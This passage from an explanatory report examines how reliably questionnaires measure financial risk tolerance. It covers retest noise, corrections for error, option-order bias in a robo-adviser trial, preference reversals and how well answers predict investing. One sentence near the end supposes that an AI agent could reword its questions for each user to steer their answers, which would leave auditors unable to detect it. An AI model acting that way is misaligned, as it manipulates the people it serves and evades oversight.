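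In *How Much Does Risk Tolerance Change?*, Sahm (2007) looked for the causes of real change, using 18,625 answers to the income gamble collected over ten years from 12,003 people aged 45 to 70. Risk tolerance fell by about 1.7% with each year of age. It rose by about 9% with every ten-point rise in an index of consumer confidence, though this effect seemed to fade within a year. Changes in income or wealth had no measurable effect, and losing a job or being diagnosed with a serious illness had no clear effect. But people who would lose a job later in the study were already 19% more tolerant of risk than people who never would, probably because bolder people choose riskier careers. An adviser who met them only after the layoff might have thought it had made them more willing to take risks.

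Sahm could link some of the variation in answers to events and characteristics such as age, sex and education, and 73% of that part came from lasting differences between people. This does not mean the answers have a reliability of 0.73, because most of the variation had no such link. The unexplained variation had a lasting part with a standard deviation of 0.72 and a temporary part with a standard deviation of 1.55. When the standard deviations are squared and the variances added up, lasting differences account for only about a fifth of all the variation.

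Sahm treats the fleeting part of people's answers as error, but allows that it may include brief, real shifts in attitude. Answers fluctuated more among people with less schooling and among those who tended to answer questions about probability with 0, 50 or 100, as we would expect if the fluctuation came from confusion. Answers also fluctuated more among people with lower incomes and less wealth, but this is weaker evidence of confusion, since those people may have less settled lives.

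Whether a brief shift matters depends on the task. A mood that lasts a week is as useless as an accidental wrong answer when an agent is choosing a pension that runs for 40 years, but it might be exactly the information the agent needs to book a hotel for tonight.

### How much weight to give one answer

If half the variation in answers is error, an adviser shouldn't take an unusual answer at face value. People who give extreme answers include some with extreme attitudes and others whose error happened to push them that way, so on average their attitudes are less extreme than what they said. Truman Kelley published a correction for this in 1927. Bakshi and colleagues use a version that also draws on facts about the client:

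best estimate = prediction from facts + weight × (answer − prediction from facts)

weight = (reliability − share explained by facts) / (1 − share explained by facts)

In the Survey of Consumer Finances, age, education, income and wealth explain 0.21 of the variance in answers. With a reliability of 0.47, the weight is:

(0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.26 / 0.79 = 0.33

The facts leave 0.79 of the variation in answers unexplained, of which 0.26 is attitude and 0.53 is error. So when a client's answer differs from what the facts predict, about a third of the difference is likely to reflect attitude. If the facts predict level 2 and the client ticks 3, the best estimate is 2 + 0.33 × (3 − 2), or 2.33. Suppose a firm puts level 2 in its moderate portfolio, with 60% in stocks, and level 3 in its aggressive one, with 95%. If it raised the stock share in proportion to the estimated level, this client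 would have about 72% in stocks. Without any facts about the client, the adviser would start from the average client's answer and use the reliability, 0.47, as the weight instead of 0.33.

The correction depends on several assumptions:

- The errors are unrelated both to people's attitudes and to the facts about them.
- The retest correlation measures reliability, so none of the change between interviews was real.
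- The four levels are evenly spaced, and attitudes rise or fall in a straight line with the facts.

The second assumption matters a lot. If the reliability is 0.57, the weight rises to 0.46, and if it is 0.68, the weight rises to 0.59. The third matters less. When Bakshi and colleagues treated the four levels as rough divisions of a continuous scale, they got a weight of 0.40. The formula also gives everyone the same weight, although Sahm's results suggest that some people answer much more carefully than others.

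Even if every assumption holds, the estimate is best only on average across clients with the same facts and answer. Suppose the facts predict level 2 for Carla and she ticks 1. Her estimate is 1.67, and she ends up with some stocks. This corrects for clients who ticked 1 by mistake but overrides those who meant it. The estimate also uses age and wealth as evidence of willingness to take risk, although CFA Institute, in its guide, advises keeping such facts out of a tolerance score. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and prefer to gather more information from the client. They also found that noise in this answer carries through to AI models' advice, as a later section describes.

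### Asking more than one question

Averaging several answers reduces error without replacing what the client said. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* questions, where *r* is the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For three questions with a reliability of 0.47 each, this is 1.41 / 1.94, or 0.73. Averaging three answers raises reliability because their errors partly cancel out. The variance of the attitude stays at 0.47, because the attitude is the same in all three answers, but the variance of the error falls from 0.53 to a third of that, about 0.18. The attitude then accounts for 0.47 of the total variance of 0.65.

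| Number of questions | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.90 |

A common rule of thumb is to require a reliability of at least 0.70 before using a score to make a decision about an individual, and three good questions would just meet it. They would also raise Kelley's weight on the client's own answers from 0.33 to about 0.60, because the facts still leave 0.26 of real variation unexplained but the error falls to 0.18. Asking Carla two more questions would do more to protect her stated wish than any adjustment to the formula.

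The formula assumes that the questions are parallel, meaning they measure the same attitude, are equally noisy and have unrelated errors. Three questions in one sitting may have related errors, since a bad mood can affect all the answers. Repeating one question also doesn't remove errors that a person makes every time. If a firm asked its clients about the same income gamble a hundred times, the errors that vary from one answer to the next would almost cancel out, and the average would be highly repeatable. But by Kimball and colleagues' estimates, about half of the remaining variation would be persistent error, because each client would misread the question in the same way every time.

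Evidence from real questionnaires broadly supports asking more questions. Bagaïni and colleagues found measures with several questions considerably more reliable than single questions. For one risk-tolerance test, *The intertemporal persistence of Risk Tolerance Scores* reports that first scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in retest scores. If that figure refers to first scores alone, it implies a retest correlation of at least 0.77. *A longitudinal study of financial risk tolerance* (2012) found that people's scores changed only slightly from year to year over five years. But adding questions doesn't always help. When Frey and colleagues combined several lottery tasks into one score, the combined score was not much more stable than the scores on individual tasks, perhaps because the tasks had too little in common.

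A longer questionnaire can also identify the clients whose scores are least reliable. CFA Institute's *Trusting Clients’ Financial Risk Tolerance Survey Scores (Summary)* (2019) describes a study by Neil Hartnett, Paul Gerrans and Robert Faff of 3,110 clients of advisory firms who took a 25-question risk tolerance test at least twice between 2001 and 2009. The researchers measured how much each client's answers varied within a single test, from cautious on one question to bold on another. The clients whose answers varied most also had the scores that changed most by the next test, and changes in their circumstances or the economy did not readily explain why. The researchers suggest that advisers retest the fifth of clients whose answers vary most. This check would miss a client who ticks the middle box on every question without reading, because those answers don't vary.

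Clients' answers also varied less on the second test, which may be a sign of learning. Clients may have learned only how the test works, which would make their first scores noisier than their second. Or they may have worked out what they think about risk, in which case their first scores partly recorded an attitude that was still forming. Either way, an adviser should give the second score more weight, but the Spearman-Brown formula assumes that both are equally good.

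## Whether the way of asking changes the answer

Averaging several answers doesn't remove an error that comes from the question itself, such as a push towards the bolder options. To include that push, the earlier sum needs a third term:

answer = attitude + effect of the question + random error

Suppose Anna's true score is 25, and the wording of her firm's questionnaire adds 3 points to every client's score. The random errors have a standard deviation of 5.8 points, as before. If Anna took the questionnaire ten times, the random error in her average would shrink to about 1.8 points, but the average would still be near 28, which would classify her as an aggressive investor. A retest wouldn't expose the problem, because adding the same 3 points to every score doesn't change anyone's rank. To find the effect, somebody has to ask the question in two ways, preferably to randomly assigned groups.

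### The same options in reverse order

*FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 3,146 members of the American Association of Individual Investors, about 92% of whom had invested for more than 20 years. One question, of a kind that robo-advisers often use, asked how large a fall in a $100,000 portfolio they could tolerate over a year, with four options from 10% to 40%. To test whether the order of the options affected the answers, the researchers put 10% at the top of the list for a random half of the investors and 40% at the top for the other half.

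When the 40% loss came last, 28% of investors chose it (439 of 1,550), compared with 39% when it came first (611 of 1,576). The difference is about 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 7 to 14.

Yan and colleagues think that people start from the first option they read and don't move far enough away from it, which psychologists call anchoring. Another possible cause is haste, since a hurried person may stop at the first acceptable option. To separate the two, the researchers compared people who finished the survey quickly with people who took longer. The order effect on questions of opinion, relative to factual questions, was larger among slower respondents, and they read this as evidence for anchoring. But on a scale from 0 to 100, their estimates imply an effect on questions of opinion of about 4.4 points for the slower half and 3.8 for the faster half, a difference too small to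 show much about the cause.

### From a higher score to a riskier purchase

People who answer an anonymous survey lose nothing if they answer carelessly, so Yan and colleagues ran a preregistered trial with 7,141 clients of a robo-adviser in China. Its questionnaire has 11 questions and produces a score from 18 to 89, which places clients in one of five categories, from C1 (most cautious) to C5 (boldest). From October 2024, clients with even account numbers saw the lowest-scoring option first in every question, and those with odd numbers saw the highest-scoring option first.

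Putting the high-scoring options first raised the average score by 3.35 points, from 65.2 to 68.5. The top category, C5, starts at 69, so a few points decided the category for many clients. With the high-scoring options first, 57% of clients (2,035 of 3,599) were placed in C5, compared with 48% (1,697 of 3,542) when those options came last.

| Outcome | Effect of putting high-scoring options first | Standard error | 95% interval |
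|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | +3.35 points | 0.31 | 2.7 to 4.0 |
| Share of clients in C5 | +8.6 percentage points | 1.2 | 6.3 to 10.9 |
| Share of clients in C1 | −2.4 percentage points | 0.4 | −3.2 to −1.5 |
| Money put into the "Aggressive" strategy, among buyers of robo-advised products | +3,280 yuan | 1,660 | 30 to 6,530 |
| Money put into the riskiest self-directed products, among buyers of such products | +3,090 yuan | 1,840 | −520 to 6,700 |
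| Share of clients who bought any robo-advised product | −2.5 percentage points | 1.05 | −4.6 to −0.5 |
| Share of clients who bought any self-directed product | −1.8 percentage points | 0.9 | −3.5 to 0.0 |

The effect on scores and categories is beyond reasonable doubt. As a check, Yan and colleagues compared clients with odd and even account numbers among 3,142 who joined after the trial, when the order no longer depended on the number. They found a difference of only 0.4 points (standard error 0.6). The effects on money are much less certain. The extra 3,280 yuan (roughly $470) is about 12% of the average purchase of robo-advised products, but the true figure could be close to zero or twice as large.

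The trial measured the difference between the two orders, not the error in either one. Some option has to come first, so the cautious-first version may have made clients look too timid, just as the other made them look too bold. The order of the options accounts for only about 2% of the variation in scores, so the effect on any one client is small, but it matters because it shifts scores in the same direction across a whole client base.

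A higher score could change what clients buy through nudges and compliance rules. A C5 client's report begins "Your risk profile is Aggressive", and the adviser's riskiest strategy, with 47% in stocks, is also called Aggressive. A C4 client who tries to open an account for that strategy gets a warning. Under the compliance rules, the adviser rates its products from R1 to R5, and a C4 client who wants an R5 product normally has to retake the questionnaire and score high enough for C5. C1 clients, at the cautious end, can't invest in stocks at all, according to Yan and colleagues' slides on the trial. Either 2.2% or 4.5% of clients faced that ban, depending on the order of the options.

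The trial can't show how much each channel contributed. Clients who scored just high enough for C5, from 69 to 71, bought about 1,420 yuan more of the R5 products than clients who scored from 66 to 68, and the researchers found no such jump at two other scores they tried. They take this as support for the compliance channel, but warn that clients may have retaken the questionnaire to reach C5. The label also changes to "Aggressive" at 69, so nudging could also explain the jump.

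Fewer clients bought anything when the high-scoring options came first. Compliance can't explain this, because higher categories come with fewer restrictions, which should have made purchases more common. Yan and colleagues suggest that the nudge backfired because the adviser steered some clients towards strategies they found too risky, and they decided not to invest. This is plausible, but nobody asked the clients why they didn't invest.

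The drop in participation also makes the extra 3,280 yuan harder to interpret, because that figure compares only the people who bought something. If the most cautious clients left, the average purchase of the Aggressive strategy would rise among the rest without any of them changing their plans. Yan and colleagues also estimate that clients whom the order moved into C5 put 44,260 yuan more into the strategy (standard error 22,280). That estimate is the same 3,280 yuan divided by the share of buyers who changed category, roughly 7%, so it has the same weakness and isn't independent evidence.

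### Choosing a bet and pricing it

A more drastic change is to ask people for a price instead of a choice. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of bets for which the two questions would give opposite answers. This is one pair:

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
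| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Big bet | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. But 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the big bet in every pair where they had chosen the safe one, a pattern called preference reversal. The opposite pattern, choosing the big bet and pricing the safe one higher, was rare, and 144 students never showed it.

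Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people pricing a bet start from the prize, which is already in dollars, and adjust it downwards by too little. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. On average, the students priced the big bets $3.56 above what they were worth and the safe bets 7 cents below. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets also supports this explanation. The larger the big bet's prize was relative to the safe bet's, the more people priced the big bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio of the prizes had no relation to which bet they chose (−0.03).

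Real money and careful thought reduced the reversals but did not eliminate them. In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for cash and answered each question three times, with reminders of their earlier answers before the last round. They still priced the big bet higher in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safe one, compared with 83% in the first experiment. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the effect again among gamblers in Las Vegas, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

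One student's answers show why repeating a question doesn't solve the problem. In an interview transcript, Lichtenstein and Slovic question a student who three times chose an almost certain 400 points over a 31% chance of 1,600 points. He also priced both bets three times, asking 400 points each time for the first and 500, 650 and 550 for the second. He said he was satisfied with his answers. A retest of either question alone would have shown him to be highly reliable, but an agent that learned from his choices would get him the safe bet, while one that learned from his prices would get him the riskier bet.

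### Whether noise could explain the reversals

Many psychologists take reversals as evidence that people construct their preferences while answering. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that a person with a perfectly stable preference can also give different answers to the two questions if one is noisier than the other.

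Suppose a 50% chance of $30 is worth $13 to someone, so they slightly prefer $14 for certain. If random error shifts their valuation of the gamble by about $1 when they choose, they will take the $14 about 84% of the time. If it shifts their valuation by about $4 when they name a price, their price will be below $14 only about 60% of the time. They would look more cautious when choosing than when pricing, although their preference never changed. But errors that are equally likely to raise or lower the valuation can't make most of a person's choices favor the sure amount while most of their prices favor the gamble.

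O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this reasoning to 323 earlier experiments and to 424 from two recent papers. People looked more cautious in choices than in prices in 72% of the first set and 80% of the second. Yet even under their strictest assumptions for this test, the researchers could rule out stable preferences in only 20% of the first set and 12% of the second.

The recent experiments allowed a more powerful test because the same people had both made choices and named values. The test ruled out stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. Choices were more cautious than valuations in about half of the groups and less cautious in the rest, so an adviser can't correct for the difference by making every stated price a little more cautious. The test assumes that attitudes and errors follow a bell curve, and some of these results may mean only that they don't.

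The 1971 results are hard to explain by noise alone. Across the six pairs in the first experiment, students chose the safe bet 51% of the time but priced it higher only 12% of the time. These figures could fit students who preferred the big bets and chose almost at random. But when students chose a safe bet and then priced the big bet higher, they rated the strength of their choice at 3.1 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). People choosing at random don't usually report a strong preference.

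### Why tests of risk attitude disagree

If people's prices and choices can imply different preferences between the same bets, it is less surprising that different tests give different results for the same person. In *The risk elicitation puzzle*, Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) gave the adults in the Basel-Berlin study six tasks with real money at stake. In one, people pumped up a balloon on a screen, earning money with each pump but losing it all if the balloon burst. In another, they turned over cards that added to their winnings until they stopped or hit a losing card.

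In both tasks, people decide when to stop. Yet 79% of people took more risk in the card task than someone who cared only about average winnings would, while nobody did in the balloon task. How much risk people took compared with others also changed from task to task. Correlations between pairs of tasks ranged from 0.06 to 0.34, with 0.14 for the balloon and card tasks. This poor agreement is called the "risk elicitation puzzle".

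Random error accounts for part of the disagreement between tasks. The average retest correlation for behavioural tasks in the Basel-Berlin study was 0.46, so two typical tasks would correlate at about 0.46 even if they measured the same attitude. The 15 correlations among the six tasks average 0.16. Correcting for random error, by dividing 0.16 by 0.46, suggests that the attitudes behind two tasks correlate at about 0.35. With the lower reliability of 0.25 that Bagaïni and colleagues estimated, the figure rises to 0.64. Neither figure is close to 1, so something besides random error must also make the tasks disagree.

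Pedroni and colleagues argue that each task prompts a different way of deciding. They fitted three models of decision-making to people's behaviour in three of the tasks, and only 17% of people were best described by the same model in all three. Differences in people's skill with numbers explained little of the disagreement. The researchers suggest that people may construct their preferences in response to the task.

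Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, suggest instead that people knowingly take different risks in different tasks. They gave 198 students four tasks and asked them after each one how risky their decision had been. The students' choices were compatible with a single attitude to risk in fewer than half of the comparisons between tasks, but on average their ratings closely followed how much risk they had taken in each task. Holzmeister and Stefan conclude that we shouldn't be too quick to call such behaviour inconsistent.

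Their evidence counts against the explanation that students were simply confused. But a student can see that a bet is risky without having any reason to want more risk in that task than in another.

A third possibility is that the tasks give different results because they look so different, with balloons in one and tables of numbers in another. *How to reveal people's preferences* tested this by presenting several popular methods in the same format, and agreement between them was still low. According to *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion* (2023), researchers have proposed more than 100 methods but don't agree on why the results differ or which method is the most accurate.

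For an adviser, the worst part is that the order of people from cautious to bold depends on the method, so no single adjustment will make the results agree. Clatterbuck and colleagues also find this troubling. If one test just made everyone look 10% bolder than another, a firm could subtract the difference.

### Who writes the question

A firm that earns more when its clients buy stock funds could list the boldest options first. Going by the Chinese trial, it could expect about 86 more clients in every 1,000 to land in the top category. These clients would have ticked the boxes themselves, and their files would contain answers that justify what they bought. Neither the clients nor an inspector reading the files could tell whose category had changed because of the order. Detecting the effect would require a comparison with clients who saw the options in a different order.

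Yan and colleagues raise this danger but do not accuse the adviser of exploiting it. They add that inferring clients' attitudes from their purchases instead of their answers may not help, because the order of the options could also change what clients buy.

In the American survey, reversing the options shifted answers to opinion questions by an average of 4.1 points on the scale from 0 to 100, but had no detectable average effect on factual questions such as age, gender and education (0.4 points, standard error 0.5). Only one of the seven factual questions, on years of investing experience, showed an effect (1.2 points, standard error 0.6). People may struggle to remember when they started investing, or the result may be chance, since seven tests at the usual 5% level have about a 30% chance of producing at least one false positive.

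So a firm can't easily steer what clients already know about themselves. This gives clients only limited protection, because the largest effect in the survey was on the question about time horizon. Half of the investors chose the longest horizon, "Beyond my lifespan (estate)", when it came first, but only 35% did when it came last. Advisers treat the horizon as one of the facts that determine risk capacity, the limit on risk that is meant to hold whatever the client's attitude. The horizon may be a fact for someone saving for a house deposit, but it is closer to an opinion for a wealthy 68-year-old with no particular plans for the money. If a firm steers that client's answer, it also weakens the limit.

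The order of the options even shifted how people said they would vote (3.5 points, standard error 1.7), although the survey closed the day before the 2020 presidential election. The average for factual questions also combines two groups that responded differently. Yan and colleagues' estimates imply that reversing the options moved the factual answers of the faster half of respondents about 1.8 points towards the top of the list, while the slower half showed no such tendency. The order of the options may therefore influence even factual answers when a person is in a hurry.

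For an individual client, Yan and colleagues recommend asking two questions about risk tolerance, one with the boldest option at the top and one with it at the bottom, and averaging the results so that the two biases roughly cancel out. Randomizing the order for each client is a good way to estimate a group's average attitude, but it doesn't help Anna, because her answer would still be skewed in a direction set by chance.

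Neither method addresses the deeper disagreement between choices and prices, where no one knows which question to trust. Both also assume a fixed questionnaire. An AI agent that rewords its questions for each user could steer users just as easily, and an auditor could not compare groups of users because no group would have seen the same wording.

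## Whether the answer predicts what people then do

A firm could ask Anna several questions, average out the effect of option order, and still get a score unrelated to how she invests. Predictive validity is how strongly an answer is related to a later outcome it should predict. Researchers usually report it as a correlation, or as the correlation squared, which is the share of variation in the outcome that the answers explain. They could check Anna's answers against the investments she holds, what she does when the market falls, or how she feels about the result years later.

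Holdings are the easiest to observe, but they are a poor test if the answers determine the portfolio. Suppose a robo-adviser puts 60% of the portfolio in stocks for every client who scores as moderate, and no client overrides it. Scores would then explain all the variation in holdings, even if clients had answered at random. Behaviour in a crash is closer to what the firm needs to know, but most clients go years without one. Satisfaction depends so much on luck that surveys in 2009 and 2019 could lead to opposite conclusions about the same questionnaire.

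### Where the 15% comes from

In *Investor Risk Profiling* (2015), the investment strategist Joachim Klement wrote that questionnaires typically explain less than 15% of the variation in risky assets between investors, and later in the same work he gives a range of 5% to 15%. The only study he cites for a figure is *Retail Financial Advice* (2014), by Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, who had the records of 581,044 clients and 5,920 advisers at three Canadian firms. They tried to predict each client's equity share from 33 variables, which covered time horizon, age, sex, income, wealth, occupation and financial knowledge as well as stated risk tolerance. Together these explained 13.1% of the variation. The version published in 2017 gives 12% and cites a Swedish study that got 11.5%.

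Most of the 33 variables have nothing to do with attitude to risk, so the figure doesn't measure how well a risk questionnaire works. Attitude alone can't explain more than all the variables together. But attitude was measured by a single item on a form that advisers complete with new clients, and a well-tested questionnaire might do better. The form also gave examples of suitable investments for each option, such as bond funds and balanced funds for "low to moderate" tolerance. An adviser who simply followed the form would create a link between answer and portfolio, whatever the client felt about risk.

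Stock holdings also rose with reported risk tolerance, so the 13% does not show that advisers ignored the answers. Clients who reported the lowest tolerance held about 40% in stocks on average, and those who reported the highest held about 80%. The answers still explain little of the overall variation because few clients were at the extremes. About 52% called their tolerance moderate, 32% chose something higher and 17% something lower. The estimates imply that the lower-tolerance group held roughly 14 percentage points less in stocks than the moderate group, and the higher-tolerance group roughly 7 points more. With those gaps, the standard deviation of the group averages is about 7 points. For individual clients it is around 20 points, since the middle 80% of them ranged from 47% to 100% in stocks. The share of variation explained is the ratio of the squares, 49 / 400, or about 12%. An unusual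 answer can therefore make a big difference to a client's portfolio, although the answers explain little of the variation across all clients.

### What noise does to a correlation

Klement blames the design of the questionnaires, but part of the weakness follows from the random error in any single answer. Error makes answers more spread out without bringing them any closer to what people hold, so it lowers the correlation between the two. The effect is called attenuation, and its size depends on the reliability of both measurements:

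observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of answer × reliability of outcome)

Suppose the true correlation between attitude and equity share is 0.6, so that attitude explains 36% of the variation. If researchers measure holdings perfectly but the answers have a reliability of 0.47, as in the Survey of Consumer Finances, they will find a correlation of 0.6 × √0.47, or 0.41, and the answers will seem to explain only 17% of the variation.

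The same formula can correct the Canadian figure. If all of the 13.1% came from stated tolerance, and the reliability was again 0.47, a perfect measure of tolerance would explain 0.131 / 0.47, or 28%, of the variation. This estimate is high, because some of the 13.1% comes from facts such as age, which people report accurately. Even at 28%, the rest, more than 70%, would be due to something other than tolerance.

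Ameriks, Kézdi and colleagues (2018) properly corrected for survey error in *Heterogeneity in Expectations, Risk Tolerance, and Household Stock Shares*. They used a survey to estimate people's risk tolerance and what they expected from stocks, then compared both with the share of their money in stocks. The correction doubled the associations, but they were still only about 5% as strong as standard theory predicts. For example, the Merton-Samuelson rule predicts a gap of 38 percentage points between the stock shares of investors with risk aversions of 2 and 4. At 5% of the predicted strength, the gap would be about 2 points.

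They conclude that the rest of the shortfall probably comes from how people behave, not from errors in the survey. In a 2017 draft, Ameriks and colleagues report a smaller shortfall among MBA graduates, who had more stable beliefs and knew more about what was in their accounts. Some investors may hold the wrong amount of stock for their attitude to risk because they have lost track of what they own.

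### Why an accurate answer may not match the portfolio

People's investments can stop matching their stated attitude to risk because they leave them alone. Suppose Anna has $120,000 in stocks and $80,000 in other assets. If her stocks double in value while the rest stays flat and she does nothing, her share in stocks rises from 60% to 75%, even though her attitude to risk hasn't changed.

A client's holdings also depend on her adviser and her firm. In the Canadian data, knowing who the adviser was added more explanatory power than all 33 client variables together had. Firms translate the same answers into very different portfolios. Klement cites a 2005 thesis by D. F. Rice on 131 American questionnaires, which found that a client who gave the most cautious answer to every question would get anywhere from 0% to 70% in stocks, depending on the firm.

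Some differences in attitude don't show up in people's portfolios because there are limits on what they can hold. At least a tenth of the Canadian clients had everything in stocks. Some of them might have borrowed to buy more if they could, but the data can't distinguish them from clients who wanted exactly 100%. *What Matters to Individual Investors?* (Choi and Robertson, 2020), a representative American survey, found that the share of their money people hold in stocks also reflects risks elsewhere in their lives, their time horizon, their fear of rare disasters, and the cost and hassle of investing in stocks.

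Investors also disagree about what stocks will earn. Two people with a risk aversion of 3 might expect excess returns of 3% and 6%. At 18% volatility, the Merton-Samuelson rule would put 31% of the first person's portfolio in stocks and 62% of the second's. A perfect measure of risk tolerance would still give both people the same score, because their risk aversion is the same.

Some of what the Canadian forms missed seems personal and lasting. Among clients who changed advisers, Foerster and colleagues estimated that stable differences of any kind between clients explained 30% of the variation. In a study of more than 37,000 Swedish twins, which Klement also cites, genes explained an estimated 20% to 40% of the variation in equity holdings. Neither figure measures attitude alone, because a client may carry an old portfolio over to a new adviser, and genes could affect investing through education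 or income.

### Answers checked against real bets

The best evidence in favour of asking comes from a German study, *Individual Risk Attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2009), in which interviewers visited a representative sample of 450 adults at home. Each person rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. After another 85 questions, which took more than 20 minutes, they chose 20 times between a certain sum and a lottery with an even chance of €300 or nothing. The lottery stayed the same while the certain sum rose from €0 to €190 in steps of €10. One participant in seven was paid according to one of their choices, picked at random.

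People who rated themselves as more willing to take risks required larger certain sums to give up the lottery, about €6 more for each extra point on the scale. The relationship was very unlikely to be due to chance, and it survived controls for age, sex, height and many other characteristics. But the published estimates imply that the ratings explained only about 5% of the variation in where people switched, a correlation of about 0.23. That is weaker than the result Klement treats as a failure, although this study is considered one of the field's successful validations.

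The correlation of 0.23 is weaker evidence against self-reports than it appears, because noise in the lottery choices also lowers it. Correcting for this attenuation with the reliabilities that Bagaïni and colleagues estimated, 0.61 for self-reports and 0.25 for behavioural tasks, raises the correlation to 0.23 / √(0.61 × 0.25), or about 0.6. With the higher reliability of 0.46 for tasks in the Basel-Berlin study, it is about 0.4. The underlying link may therefore be moderately strong, but an adviser has only Anna's noisy rating to work with.

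Dohmen and colleagues also compared answers with everyday behaviour in their large German survey, which asked about risk in general and in particular areas of life. The table shows how many percentage points more likely people were to report each behaviour if their rating was one standard deviation higher (2.2 to 2.7 points on the scale), after allowing for characteristics such as age, sex, income and wealth.

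| Willingness to take risks | Household owns stocks | Plays sport | Self-employed | Smokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In general | 2.9 | 6.1 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| In financial matters | 11.7 | 6.3 | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| In sport and leisure | 5.2 | 14.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| In career | 3.5 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| In health | 2.3 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| *Share of people who do it* | *34%* | *66%* | *8%* | *29%* |

Answers to the general question were related to all four behaviours, but answers to the question about the relevant area of life predicted each one better. For stocks, the difference was fourfold. Willingness to take financial risks had no detectable relation to smoking. An agent that handles both money and travel should probably ask about willingness to take risks in each separately.

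These are not forecasts, however, because many people already owned stocks or smoked when they described their attitudes. Someone with a large stock portfolio may well tick 8 out of 10 because of the portfolio, in which case the answer reflects existing behaviour rather than predicting it.

### What changed in the 2008 crash

A market crash is a better test because investors answer the questionnaire before they decide whether to sell. Swedroe (2021), in *How useful are risk tolerance questionnaires?*, reports that many investors whom advisers had rated risk-tolerant in 2007 sold their stocks in 2008 and 2009. He gives no numbers, and showing that the scores failed would require comparing these investors with those rated cautious. If 10% of risk-tolerant clients and 30% of cautious ones sold, the scores would have predicted selling rather well, even though a large firm would still have had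 thousands of risk-tolerant clients who sold.

The most useful data come from repeated surveys of the same people as prices fell. In *Individual investor perceptions and behavior during the financial crisis*, Hoffmann, Post and Pennings (2013) surveyed Dutch brokerage clients every month from April 2008 to March 2009 and matched the answers to their trading records. In the worst months, clients' risk tolerance and expected returns fell, and they saw the market as riskier. These changes reversed towards the end of the period. Expected returns fluctuated more than risk tolerance or perceived risk.

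Other studies differ on how much risk tolerance changed. Luigi Guiso and colleagues found that Italian bank clients became more averse to risk between 2007 and 2009, while the average answer in the American Survey of Consumer Finances barely changed. Klement describes a study by Martin Weber, Elke Weber and Alen Nosic in which investors rated their own risk aversion about the same throughout the crisis, but saw stocks as riskier after prices fell and were less willing to buy them. According to Swedroe, a smaller survey of 192 investors and 155 advisers in Canada, by Sam Sivarajan and Oscar De Bruijn, also found that expected returns helped predict how much risk people took.

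If a crash changes clients' beliefs about the market more than their attitudes to risk, selling may be weak evidence that a client's risk score was wrong. Suppose David has a risk aversion of 2, which means 77% in stocks under the earlier market assumptions. After the crash, he expects an excess return of 3% instead of 5%, and volatility of 30% instead of 18%. His stock share should then fall to 0.03 / (2 × 0.09), or 17%, even though his risk aversion is still 2. He may be too pessimistic, but that would be an error in his market forecast.

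This adds to the case against asking people what they would do in a crash. To answer, David has to predict what he will believe about the market after the fall, as well as how he will feel. Even the size of the imaginary sum can change the answer. Klement asked 489 people online whether they would buy, hold or sell after a stock moved. He described the same moves to different groups as percentages, as changes in a $100 investment or as changes in a $10 million one. The share who would sell was typically about a third higher in the $10 million version. He infers that questionnaires, which use percentages or small sums, make people look bolder than they are. He may be right, but few of his respondents will ever have $10 million at stake, and their losses were hypothetical.

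Klement thinks life experience may predict investing better than any of these questions. He cites Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel, who found that people who lived through the Great Depression as young children were less likely to own stocks, even 40 years later. But he doesn't say how much of the variation experience explains, so it can't be compared with the 13%. The finding also doesn't show whether the Depression changed people's tolerance for losses or their expectations of stocks. The difference matters to an adviser because a client with outdated expectations might change their mind after seeing the figures.

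### Choices as the judge of words

Klement recommends looking at what clients have done, using a diary of their investments or old bank statements, because "nothing conveys the truth more than the actual investment behavior of an investor". But much of his evidence is about how other people shape that behaviour. He cites a finding that someone who moves to a community where stock ownership is 10 percentage points higher becomes about 4 percentage points more likely to own stocks. If neighbours influence whether someone owns stocks, that person's portfolio doesn't reflect only their own wishes.

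A correlation between answers and holdings doesn't show which of the two is at fault. The 13% could mean that clients describe themselves badly or that their portfolios serve them badly. Reading it as a failure of the questions assumes that a person's true goal is whatever they choose, which is the point in dispute. Suppose Anna truthfully tells her adviser that she is moderate, and he puts 95% of her money in stocks because he likes them. In a validation study, her answer would count as a bad prediction, although "aggressive" would have counted as a good one if she had ticked it to please him.

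The reasoning isn't circular if the firm only wants to predict what clients will do. It can compare their scores with what they did in the last crash to find out who is likely to sell in the next one, without deciding whether they truly wanted to sell. An agent acting for someone does have to decide what that person truly wants. Suppose a traveller says she hates layovers, but her employer booked long ones on all five of her past trips. Her statement doesn't predict her record, and an agent that discarded it for that reason would book her another trip with a long layover.

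## A legal duty to ask, and what it achieved

In most developed markets, the law requires financial advisers to give suitable advice, so they have to ask about a client's goals, finances and willingness to take risk. The duty rests on the assumption that advice is better when advisers have to ask. British inspections and Canadian account records offer a partial test of that assumption.

### Four steps, and how each can fail

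Suppose Anna takes her $200,000 to a human adviser. He asks about her goals, finances and attitude to risk. He uses her answers to assess how much risk she is willing and able to take, and decides that the level is moderate. He matches her with a product, such as a fund with 60% in stocks, and keeps a record of her answers and why the fund suits her.

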